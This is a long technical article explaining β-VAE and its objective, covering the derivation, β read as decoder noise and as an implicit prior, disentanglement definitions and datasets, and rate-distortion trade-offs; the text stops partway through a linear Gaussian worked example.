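# β-VAE: the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction, and what the 2017 paper showed about recovering latent factors

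## Variational autoencoders and the idea of a disentangled code

β-VAE is a method for training a neural network, without labels, to summarise each image as a short list of numbers, so that each number tracks one thing about the image, such as where an object stands or how large it is. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), a group at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *β-VAE*, a paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations. The method takes an existing model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), and multiplies one term of its training objective by a weight β, usually above 1. The group reported that the numbers then lined up with separate causes of variation in several image collections, often at the price of blurrier reconstructions.

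### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling proposed the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) as a way to fit models with hidden variables to large datasets. The VAE models an image $x$ as generated in two steps. It first draws a code $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$. The code is a vector of perhaps ten coordinates, called latents, which are independent standard normal variables under the prior. Then a neural network, the decoder, turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

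Fitting the model means finding decoder weights that make the training images probable. The probability of one image is an integral over every code that could have produced it, $p(x)=\int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz$, which cannot be computed exactly because it contains a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore added a second network, the encoder, which takes an image and returns a distribution over the codes that plausibly produced it, the posterior $q(z|x)$. In the standard form, the posterior is a Gaussian with diagonal covariance, so the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent $j$, and no correlations between latents. Kingma and Welling describe the diagonal form as a simplification that the method does not require.

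Training passes an image through the encoder, draws a code from the resulting Gaussian and decodes it. A bare random draw would stop the gradient from reaching the encoder's weights, so the VAE computes the draw as

$$z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\,\epsilon_j,\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The randomness now comes from the external input $\epsilon_j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are used only in ordinary arithmetic, which backpropagation can handle. Kingma and Welling found that one draw of $\epsilon$ per image was enough with batches of about 100 images.

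The training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), "evidence" being another name for $p(x)$. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives it in a few lines. For every code $z$, $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z|x)$, where $p(z|x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule would give. Take logarithms, average over codes from the encoder, and multiply and divide by $q(z|x)$:

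$$\log p(x)=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]+\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}\right].$$

The second average is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Leave it out and the remaining part cannot exceed $\log p(x)$, which makes that part a lower bound. The gap is exactly the divergence between the encoder's posterior and the true one, so a better encoder gives a tighter bound. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(z)\,p(x|z)$ splits the bound into the two terms that matter for everything about β-VAE:

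$$\text{ELBO}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction term}}-\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}.$$

The reconstruction term is large when the decoder, given a code drawn for an image, assigns high probability to that image. The KL term measures how far the encoder's posterior for the image is from the prior. (This differs from the gap above, which is a divergence involving the true posterior.) A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β.

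For a diagonal Gaussian and a standard normal prior the KL term needs no sampling. Kingma and Welling give it in closed form:

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right).$$

If a code has two latents and the encoder returns $\mu_1=1.5$, $\sigma_1=0.2$ and $\mu_2=0$, $\sigma_2=1$ for an image, the first latent contributes $\tfrac12(2.25+0.04-1+3.22)\approx2.25$ nats to the KL divergence from the prior (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The second contributes nothing because its distribution is the same as the prior, so it carries no information about this image. If $\sigma_1$ rises to 0.5, the first latent's KL falls to about 1.44 nats, but the decoder has to reconstruct the image from a noisier value. Training balances KL against reconstruction for every latent and every image. A latent drifts to the prior if it doesn't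 improve reconstruction enough to offset its KL, and Higgins and colleagues found latents with a KL close to zero alongside a handful of informative ones.

### What counts as disentangled

The ELBO does not require a code that a person could interpret. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) note in *InfoGAN* that it is easy to construct a perfect generative model whose representation is arbitrarily bad. The goal of learning a better representation goes back to *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) that treats data as the product of several explanatory factors that tend to vary independently of one another. For instance, light sources, object shapes and surface materials together produce a picture. Work on β-VAE usually calls these generative factors, meaning the independent quantities, such as position or scale, from which the images were produced.

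Higgins and colleagues, citing that review, define a disentangled representation as one where "single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors" and change relatively little when other factors change. They expect such a representation to help with new combinations of factors. For example, a simulator that draws shape, colour and size independently can produce a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. If the code represents these factors separately, a simple classifier that has learned the boundary for shape should still work when size and colour take new values.

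A code can fail this definition without losing any information. Suppose the images differ in only two factors, an object's horizontal position $a$ and its size $b$, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. One encoder outputs $z_1=a$ and $z_2=b$. Another outputs

$$z_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The second code determines the factors exactly, since $a=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, so a decoder that first computes $a$ and $b$ can draw the same images as before. But the second code is entangled, because moving the object sideways changes both latents, and neither latent alone determines position or size. For example, an object at $a=1$ with size $b=0$ and an object at $a=0$ with size $b=1$ both have $z_1\approx0.71$.

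Requiring the latents to be statistically independent does not fix the definition either, because if $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normals, so are the two mixed latents. Higgins and colleagues note that classical methods such as principal component analysis project data onto independent directions, which need not match the generative factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, later proved that disentangling without labels is impossible unless the model and the data have suitable biases.

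The 2017 definition is narrower than its source. Bengio and colleagues wanted to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical, and expected some factors, such as an object's position in space, to need several numbers. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise reads them as asking that each factor occupy "just a few dimensions". A rotation angle, for example, returns to its start after a full turn, so one latent on a straight line must break the circle somewhere, while two latents can hold the angle's sine and cosine. Strictly requiring one latent per factor would count the two-latent solution as a fault.

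Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, adopt the one-to-one definition but call it simplistic because it excludes factors that correlate or form hierarchies. They also note that the field has no canonical definition. *Disentangled Representation Learning*, a survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), presents a group-theoretic definition alongside the intuitive one. The experiments on β-VAE use the intuitive definition.

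The simplest way to look for disentanglement is a latent traversal. Researchers encode an image, change one latent in steps while holding the others fixed, and decode at each step to get a row of pictures. Higgins and colleagues varied the latent from −3 to 3, three standard deviations of the prior on either side. With the first code in the example above, changing $z_1$ moves the object and leaves its size alone. With the second code, the object moves and grows at once. Kim and Mnih accept traversals as a sign that a model has failed, but consider them unsuitable for ranking methods, since a fair comparison would require a person to judge rows from many reference images, random seeds and points during training. Where the true factors are known, researchers can compute a score instead, and the 2017 paper proposed one.

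### Earlier attempts

Most earlier methods required some information about the factors. Some trained part of the code to match labels. Chen and colleagues mention bilinear models that separate style from content, and a network that separates a face's identity from the viewpoint. Others used weaker information, such as pairs of images known to differ in only one factor.

The Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network (DC-IGN) belongs to the latter group, and the 2017 paper used it as its semi-supervised baseline. In the paper of the same name, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) trained a VAE with 200 latents on rendered faces, in batches of 20. Each batch varied one of four things: the face's azimuth (its left-right angle), its elevation, the direction of the light, or the properties of the face itself, such as identity and expression. They reserved one latent for each of the first three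 and left 197 for the last. If the batch varied azimuth, training replaced all the other latents with their batch averages before decoding, so that the azimuth latent alone had to account for every difference between the images. On the backward pass, a weak correction pulled the other latents towards their averages. The method is never given the actual angles, but someone must know the factors beforehand and sort the images accordingly, which is rarely possible outside a graphics program.

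One unsupervised attempt, *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012), proposed a model family meant to separate factors such as identity and facial expression. Chen and colleagues object that it handles only discrete factors and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number.

InfoGAN builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images while a second network tries to tell these images from real ones. Nothing stops a plain GAN from using its noise in a tangled way. InfoGAN sets aside a few of the inputs as a code $c$ and adds a reward for mutual information between $c$ and the generated image, which measures how much the image reveals about $c$. Since this quantity can't be computed directly, an auxiliary network tries to recover $c$ from the image, and its success gives a lower bound on the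 mutual information. On the handwritten digits in MNIST, a code with ten possible values came to represent the digit. Matching each value to one digit classified the images with 5% error, with no labels used in training. Two continuous codes controlled slant and width.

Higgins and colleagues credit InfoGAN as the first scalable unsupervised approach to disentangling, but they list several weaknesses: unstable training, less varied samples, sensitivity to the number and type of codes the user picks in advance, and no proper encoder for inferring the code of a given image. A VAE has an encoder and trains stably, so it was a natural starting point for an alternative.

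The same group had put β in front of the KL term a year earlier, though without the name β-VAE, in the preprint *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016). Drawing on neuroscience, they argued that an infant's visual system learns by removing redundancy and seeking statistically independent components in a stream of smoothly changing objects. They used a larger β to encourage the first two, and data with finely spaced factor values to provide the smooth change. On images of simple 2D shapes, a model with ten latents and β = 4 used one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and two for rotation, while the other five reverted to the prior. When trained on about 55% of the factor combinations, the β = 4 model still did well on the combinations it had never seen.

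Most of these comparisons set β = 4 against β = 0, which removes the KL term altogether and so is not an ordinary VAE. The preprint's results at β = 1, which is one, sit awkwardly with the later paper. It lists the rotation of 3D chairs among the factors disentangled at β = 1, whereas the 2017 paper reports that a VAE with β = 1 mixes a chair's rotation with its width. The two experiments differed in image size, number of latents and type of decoder, and the balance between the two terms of the objective depends on all three. (Later authors, Kim and Mnih among them, often cite the 2017 paper as "Higgins et al. 2016", the year of its submission, which invites confusion with the preprint.)

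### The test datasets

Six image collections recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Images | Factors and number of values |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280, binary | shape 3 (square, oval, heart), scale 6, rotation 40, x-position 32, y-position 32 |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000, colour | shape 4, scale 8, orientation 15, floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10 |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 in each of three versions, colour | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two joints of a robot arm 40 each |
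| 3D Faces | 239,840, greyscale | no complete labels |
| 3D Chairs | 86,366, colour | no complete labels |
| CelebA | 202,599, colour photographs of celebrities | no complete labels |

The first three contain every combination of factor values exactly once, so the number of images is the product of the number of values for each factor (for dSprites, 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32). The factors are therefore independent by construction, as the 2017 definition assumes, though they seldom are in ordinary photographs. Higgins and colleagues made dSprites for their own experiments and chose it because only the five factors vary. However, no encoder can recover the full labelled angle of a square or an oval from the image, because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn and an oval after a 180-degree turn.

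The MPI3D dataset avoids that problem. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes a closed rig in which a robot arm holds 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. The objects are mounted so that their axes of symmetry never align with the arm's movements. One version of the dataset consists of photographs of this rig, and the other two are a realistic and a simplified computer rendering of it. Researchers can therefore test on camera images with all seven factors known.

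The chairs and faces datasets are renderings of 3D models. The 2017 paper treats a chair's azimuth as labelled, but leg style and chair width have no true values to compare a code with. For these two datasets and CelebA, Kim and Mnih could judge disentanglement only from latent traversals.

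## The β-weighted objective and its derivation

Higgins and colleagues derive their objective from a limit on how far the encoder's posteriors can be from the prior. They suppose that a simulator produces each image from two groups of factors: independent ones, such as position and scale, and others that depend on one another. A separate latent should capture each independent factor. The dependent factors can stay entangled, but only in other latents. The code therefore needs at least as many latents as independent factors.

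### From a constraint to a weight

The derivation starts with the constrained problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the prior below a limit ε.

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)<\varepsilon$$

Here θ and φ are the weights of the decoder and the encoder, and the outer average runs over the dataset. A Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective with the help of a multiplier β, which cannot be negative:

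$$\mathcal F=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-\beta\,\big(D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))-\varepsilon\big).$$

A KL above the limit ε lowers $\mathcal F$ in proportion to the excess. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints, require $\beta\,(D_{KL}-\varepsilon)=0$ at a solution. So either β is zero and the constraint has no effect, or β is positive and the KL equals ε.

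Multiplying out the bracket leaves a term $+\beta\varepsilon$. It contains no network weights, so dropping it does not change which weights are best. What remains is the β-VAE objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

At β = 1 it is the ELBO. Since β and ε are both non-negative, $\mathcal L$ can never exceed $\mathcal F$.

The paper states the KL constraint for a single image but uses one β for all images. Strictly, limiting the KL of every image would require a separate multiplier for each. A single β corresponds to a limit on the average KL over the dataset, so a complicated image can use more nats than a plain one.

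### Fixed β, floating ε

In the constrained problem, one chooses ε and solves for β. In practice, Higgins and colleagues set β beforehand, and training determines the KL by balancing it against the reconstruction term.

The direction of the effect is predictable, at least for ideal training. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) proves that the KL at the optimum never rises as β grows. Suppose model A is the best at weight $\beta_A$, with reconstruction term $R_A$ and KL term $K_A$, and model B is the best at a larger weight $\beta_B$. Neither can beat the other at the other's own weight, so

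$$R_A-\beta_AK_A\ge R_B-\beta_AK_B,\qquad R_B-\beta_BK_B\ge R_A-\beta_BK_A.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_B-\beta_A)(K_A-K_B)\ge0$, so $K_B$ cannot exceed $K_A$.

An appendix to the 2017 paper gives β a more exact meaning. Let $G(\varepsilon)$ be the best average reconstruction term that any weights can reach within the budget. Then

$$\frac{dG}{d\varepsilon}=\beta^*(\varepsilon),$$

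where $\beta^*$ is the multiplier at the solution. At the optimum, small changes in the weights or in β have no first-order effect on $\mathcal F$, so a slightly larger budget acts only through the explicit term βε. β is therefore an exchange rate. At β = 4, the last nat that the budget admits raises the log-probability of the image by 4 nats. A latent with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, which adds 2.25 nats to the KL, has to improve the reconstruction of its image by at least 9 nats to be worth keeping.

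A single-pixel example shows how β converts to a budget of ε nats. Suppose the pixel's values are Gaussian with variance 1, the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, and both networks are linear. The smallest possible mean squared error is then $e^{-2\varepsilon}$. Up to a constant, this gives $G(\varepsilon)=-5e^{-2\varepsilon}$, whose slope is $10e^{-2\varepsilon}$. Setting the slope equal to β gives $\varepsilon=\tfrac12\ln(10/\beta)$. The budget is therefore 1.15 nats at β = 1 and 0.46 nats at β = 4, and the code carries no information when β is 10 or more.

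This conversion depends on the slope of $G$ falling steadily as ε grows, which is not guaranteed because neural networks make the problem non-convex. If the slope rises over some range of ε, no value of β selects the budgets in that range, and a sweep over β skips them. Training can also stop at weights that satisfy the KKT conditions but are not optimal. A later paper from the same group, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), proposes steering the KL towards a chosen target during training, which comes closer to setting ε directly.

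The derivation also does not give a value for β. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the best β, because it depends on the best ε, which differs between datasets and architectures. They propose choosing β by their disentanglement score when some factor labels exist, and by inspecting latent traversals otherwise.

### A looser bound on the likelihood

The KL divergence is never negative, so raising its weight above 1 cannot increase the objective. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) concludes that for β ≥ 1, the β-VAE objective is at most the ELBO and therefore remains a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. This bound is looser than the ELBO by $(\beta-1)$ times the KL. For example, at β = 4, an image with a KL of 20 nats has an objective 60 nats below its ELBO. When β is below 1, the objective can exceed $\log p(x)$.

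A valid bound is not necessarily a good training target for the likelihood. *Non-equilibrium physics* also proves that the ELBO of the optimal model is highest at β = 1, because only there does training maximise the ELBO itself. A model that is optimal for another β can at most match it. Higgins and colleagues accept a lower ELBO. They call the log-likelihood a poor metric for disentangling and judge their models by other means.

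### The reason to expect disentangling

Higgins and colleagues argue that a tight KL constraint limits what the code can carry and, together with the pressure to explain the images, should favour the most efficient code. They take the images to come from at least some independent factors. Because the prior is factorised, the KL term should also favour independent latents. They therefore "hypothesise that higher values of β should encourage learning a disentangled representation", and support this with experiments rather than a proof.

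The independence step in the derivation is weak. The paper says that the KL term encourages conditional independence in $q(z|x)$, meaning that the latents are independent for a given image. But an encoder with diagonal covariance already guarantees this at every β, including β = 1. A larger β could add independence only in the aggregated posterior $q(z)$, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Even that would not be enough for disentanglement, because a code that mixes position and size can also have independent latents. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) argues more generally that no one had explained why penalising this KL term should disentangle anything.

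In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) sharpen the objection by showing that, under a standard normal prior, rotating the whole code together with its posteriors leaves the objective unchanged. An encoder with diagonal covariance generally cannot represent the rotated posteriors. Later explanations of β-VAE start from this restriction, which the 2017 argument does not use.

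### Comparing β across models

The reconstruction term is a sum over pixels and the KL term is a sum over latents, so the same β exerts a different pressure on a large image than on a small one. Higgins and colleagues therefore report a normalised value. Dividing the objective by the number of pixel values $N$ turns the reconstruction term into an average per pixel value. Writing the KL term as $M$ times its average over the $M$ latents then leaves the weight

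$$\beta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\beta M}{N}.$$

The settings in the 2017 paper give these values:

| Dataset | Decoder | β | Latents $M$ | Pixel values $N$ | $\beta_{\text{norm}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Bernoulli | 4 | 10 | 4,096 | 0.0098 |
| 3D Chairs | Bernoulli | 5 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.039 |
| 3D Faces | Bernoulli | 20 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.156 |
| CelebA | Gaussian | 250 | 32 | 12,288 | 0.65 |

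The conversion matters to anyone who reuses a published β. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, observe that common implementations average both terms, although the bound requires sums. On dSprites with ten latents, averaging the losses with an apparent weight of 1 is equivalent to setting β = 4096/10, or about 410.

Normalising does not bring the settings closer together, however. The largest β in the table is 62.5 times the smallest, and the largest normalised β is about 67 times the smallest. The formula also counts latents that carry no information, so adding ten latents that stay at the prior would double $\beta_{\text{norm}}$ on dSprites without changing the summed objective. Normalised β adjusts for the number of latents and the input size, but the kind of decoder matters at least as much.

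### β as the decoder's noise

A Gaussian decoder outputs a predicted image $\hat x$ and assumes that the true pixels scatter around it with some variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the image is $-\|x-\hat x\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Put this into the β-VAE objective and take β outside:

$$-\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\beta D_{KL}=\beta\left(-\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}-D_{KL}\right).$$

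The bracket is the ELBO of an ordinary VAE whose noise variance is $\beta\sigma^2$, again up to a constant. The factor β in front rescales the gradients without moving the optimum. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, give this algebra and conclude that rescaling the noise is all that β does. With the common choice $\sigma^2=1$, β simply is the assumed variance of the pixel noise. (Some papers, Rybkin and colleagues among them, print the relation as $\sigma^2=\beta/2$. That form belongs to a loss that uses the squared error without the factor ½, while the loss Rybkin and colleagues write down gives $\sigma^2=\beta$.)

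For a Gaussian decoder, the effect of β depends on the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so "β above 1" has no fixed meaning. A model with β = 250 and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ has the same optimum as one with β = 2.5 and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The effect of β also depends on the pixel units. If intensities run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and $\sigma^2$ stays at 1, every squared error grows by a factor of 65,025, and β has to grow by the same factor to give the same model. The architecture table in the 2017 paper lists the CelebA decoder only as "Gaussian", so the β of 250 used for CelebA cannot be converted into a noise level.

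Rybkin and colleagues compared VAEs with fixed and learned decoder noise on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They measured sample quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. With unit-variance decoders, the FID was 44.5 at β = 0.001, 27.9 at 0.01, 28.3 at 0.1, 70.4 at 1 and 219.3 at 10. A model with a single learned σ for all pixels had an FID of 22.3, and its noise settled at the equivalent of β = 0.006. By that standard, even β = 0.1 assumes about 17 times too much noise variance.

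Learning σ requires the $-N\ln\sigma$ term of the Gaussian log-probability, which the β-VAE loss omits. Without this term, σ would grow without limit, since assuming more noise reduces the penalty on every error. When the term is included, the best $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error per pixel. Omitting it does not matter while β is fixed, but it makes the losses of models with different β incomparable. A learned σ also absorbs any change of pixel units, so β can again be set separately, with β = 1 as a meaningful reference point. Rybkin and colleagues found that models with a learned σ gave their best samples at β = 1, but they still allow for other values when the aim is disentanglement.

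On dSprites the equivalence with noise is not exact, because the decoder there is Bernoulli: it outputs a probability $p$ that each pixel is white. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, extends the noise reading to any decoder by treating β as a temperature, which replaces the likelihood $p(x|z)$ with $p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$. Allen notes that this expression needs renormalising before it is a probability distribution. For a Gaussian the normaliser depends only on β and σ, so it drops out of training. For a Bernoulli pixel it is

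$$p^{1/\beta}+(1-p)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 4, the normalizer $p^{1/\beta} + (1-p)^{1/\beta}$ equals 1.68 for $p=0.5$ and 1.31 for $p=0.99$. It changes with the decoder's output, so it cannot be dropped from the training objective as a constant. This happens because a Bernoulli pixel has no separate noise parameter. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the decoder can only make a pixel noisier by moving $p$ closer to 0.5.

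Nakagawa and colleagues extend their result to other losses by treating them as quadratic when errors are small. This doesn't work for binary images, because the Bernoulli loss for a black pixel, $-\ln(1-p)$, grows in proportion to $p$ rather than $p^2$ when $p$ is small. So while β = 250 on CelebA multiplies an assumed noise variance, β = 4 on dSprites sets a trade-off between reconstruction and KL divergence that no choice of noise level reproduces.

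### β as a change of prior

Another reading moves the change from the decoder to the prior. Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017), in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior*, study β below 1, where the objective is no longer a guaranteed bound. They argue that training with such a β is approximately the same as fitting an ordinary model by variational expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring codes and refitting the model, but with a different prior. In the form that Mathieu and colleagues quote, the implicit prior is

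$$r(z)\propto q(z)^{1-\beta}\,p(z)^{\beta}.$$

At β = 1, $r(z)$ is the usual standard normal. At β = 0, it is the aggregated posterior itself, so the encoder's codes can follow any distribution without penalty. Values in between blend the two. The match with the training objective is imperfect, because the objective ignores the normalising constant of $r(z)$. Hoffman and colleagues show how to estimate this constant, and find that models with β below 1 can then reach higher likelihoods on held-out data than standard VAEs, even though their training objective is not a valid likelihood bound under the standard normal prior.

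The same formula can fail when β > 1, the range β-VAE was designed for. The exponent on $q(z)$ is then negative, which raises the implicit prior $r(z)$ where codes are rare. For example, if one latent's aggregated posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, then $r(z)$ has a finite integral only if $s^2>(\beta-1)/\beta$. At β = 4, the implicit prior exists only if the variance is above 0.75.

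Mathieu and colleagues give a version that works on both sides of 1. Stretch every latent by $\sqrt\beta$, which the decoder can undo. For Gaussian posteriors and a standard normal prior, the β-VAE objective then becomes

$$\text{ELBO}(x)+\frac{\beta-1}{2}\sum_j\ln\sigma_j^2+\text{constant}.$$

When β is above 1, the added term favors wider posteriors, which overlap more, so more images share each region of the code space. Mathieu and colleagues conclude that β works mainly by controlling this overlap and puts no other direct pressure on the latents to disentangle. A very large β stops helping because the posteriors overlap so much that the code carries little information about which image produced it.

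## Why a larger β makes reconstructions worse

A larger β lowers the KL term, and part of the KL term is the information the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. *ELBO surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) separates that part from the rest for the ordinary VAE, and the same decomposition holds at any β.

### The two parts of the KL term

The KL divergence from the prior averages the logarithm of $q(z|x)/p(z)$. Multiply and divide this ratio by the aggregated posterior $q(z)$, and the logarithm splits:

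$$\ln\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}=\ln\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}+\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Now average over the images and over the codes that the encoder draws for each of them. The left side becomes the average KL term. The logarithm of $q(z|x)/q(z)$ averages to the mutual information between image and code. The logarithm of $q(z)/p(z)$ depends only on the code, so it averages to a KL divergence between two distributions over codes:

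$$\mathbb E_x\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a code contains about the image that produced it. It is zero when every image has the same posterior, and with $N$ training images it cannot exceed $\ln N$, the information needed to pick one image out of $N$. The other part of the KL term, the mismatch with the prior, depends only on how the codes of the whole dataset are distributed. Hoffman and Johnson point out that a model can bring this mismatch close to zero without losing any modelling power. Bringing the mutual information close to zero does harm reconstruction, because a decoder cannot tell apart images with identical codes.

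β multiplies the sum of the two. Hoffman and Johnson measured how large each part is at β = 1, with VAEs trained on 60,000 binarised MNIST digits. With two latents the average KL was 7.41 nats, of which 7.20 were mutual information. With ten latents it was 19.17 nats, made up of 10.82 nats of mutual information and 8.35 of mismatch. The ceiling $\ln 60{,}000$ is about 11.0 nats, so a code from the ten-latent model almost identified the training image behind it.

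A slightly larger β could therefore reduce the mismatch first and cost little reconstruction. But the objective contains only the sum, and it rewards a nat of lost information exactly as much as a nat of reduced mismatch. (Some later methods put the extra weight only on the total correlation, the part of the mismatch that comes from dependence between latents.)

### Rate against distortion

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe a trained model by two numbers. The rate $R$ is the average KL term. The distortion $D$ is the average of $-\ln p(x|z)$, which is the reconstruction term with its sign reversed. They show that

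$$H-D\;\le\; I(x;z)\;\le\; R,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, a constant that no choice of model affects. The upper bound follows from the split above, since the mismatch with the prior is never negative. The lower bound holds because even a perfect decoder is left with whatever uncertainty about the image the code does not remove, which is $H-I(x;z)$. Together they give $D\ge H-R$. Each nat cut from the rate raises the floor under the distortion by a nat.

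A given architecture has a lowest reachable distortion at each rate. Plotted with the rate on the horizontal axis, these values form a falling curve, the rate-distortion curve. β-VAE training minimises $D+\beta R$. All models with the same value $c$ of this objective lie on the straight line $D=c-\beta R$, whose slope is −β. The best model lies on the lowest such line that still touches the curve, and on a smooth curve the two touch where the curve's own slope is −β:

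$$\frac{dD}{dR}=-\beta.$$

The slope of the curve is the exchange rate from the constrained derivation, though Alemi and colleagues print the relation without the minus sign. A larger β moves the model left, to a steeper part of the curve. Measured reconstruction losses also rise with β. For instance, *L-VAE* (2025) reports an increase as β goes from 1 to 2.

Drawing the rate-distortion curve normally takes a separate training run for every β. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training one network whose weights are a learned function of β. That single run took 5,040 seconds, compared with 38,492 seconds for training eight separate β-VAEs.

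The decoder affects how abruptly the code loses information as β grows. Alemi and colleagues trained twelve architectures on MNIST at values of β from 0.1 to 10. One of them combined a learned prior with an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel from the code and the pixels already drawn, and so can draw a convincing digit without the code.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Reconstructions |
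|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | almost pixel-perfect |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | same digit in the same style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | usually the same digit and stroke width, other details vary |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input |

When β rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the sum of rate and distortion rises only from 80.3 to 80.6 nats, yet the code goes from holding the digit's identity to holding nothing. The bound $D\ge H-R$ explains the jump. A flexible enough model can reach the line $D=H-R$, which has slope −1, so at β = 1 all points on it are equally good. At any larger β the best point is the one with zero rate, and at any smaller β it is the opposite end, where the code holds the whole image. No β reliably selects a point in between, so Alemi and colleagues recommend setting a target rate instead.

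Higgins and colleagues used decoders that treat pixels as independent once the code is known, so the code must carry every dependency between pixels. Such a model cannot follow the straight line at low rates. Its rate-distortion curve bends instead, and increasing β gradually removes information from the code.

The independent pixels also explain why the reconstructions look blurry. When a larger β makes the posteriors of different images overlap, a code drawn for one image could also have come from similar images. The decoder produces one output for each code, and the best value for each pixel is the average over the images that share that code. If those images show a heart in slightly different places, the average is a heart with soft edges.

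### The trade-off in a linear Gaussian model

The single-pixel example extends to data with several directions, and there the whole effect of β can be worked out by hand. Suppose the data vary independently along several directions, as Gaussian data always do along their principal components. Take one direction, with mean 0 and variance λ, and give it one latent. The encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $vx$ and variance $s^2$. The decoder predicts $wz$ and assumes noise of variance 1. Up to a constant, this direction adds the following to the loss $D+\beta R$:

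$$\tfrac12\Big[(1-wv)^2\lambda+w^2s^2\Big]+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big[v^2\lambda+s^2-1-\ln s^2\Big].$$

The first bracket is the expected squared error. It has a part from shrinking the signal and a part from the encoder's noise passing through the decoder. The second bracket is twice the average KL. Setting the derivatives with respect to $v$ and $s^2$ to zero gives the best encoder for any decoder weight $w$:

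$$v=\frac{w}{w^2+\beta},\qquad s^2=\frac{\beta}{w^2+\beta}.$$

Substitute these values and write $m=w^2+\beta$. The loss shrinks to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\frac{\lambda}{m}+\ln\frac{m}{\beta}\right],$$

which is smallest at $m=\lambda$. But $m$ cannot be less than β, because $w^2$ cannot be negative. There are therefore two cases.

If λ is greater than β, the best decoder weight satisfies $w^2=\lambda-\beta$ and the posterior variance is $s^2=\beta/\lambda$. The latent carries $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda/\beta)$ nats, and the expected squared error in this direction is β. If λ is β or less, the best weight is zero, so the latent carries no information, the decoder always outputs the mean, and the error is the full variance λ.

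Take three directions with variances 16, 6 and 2.

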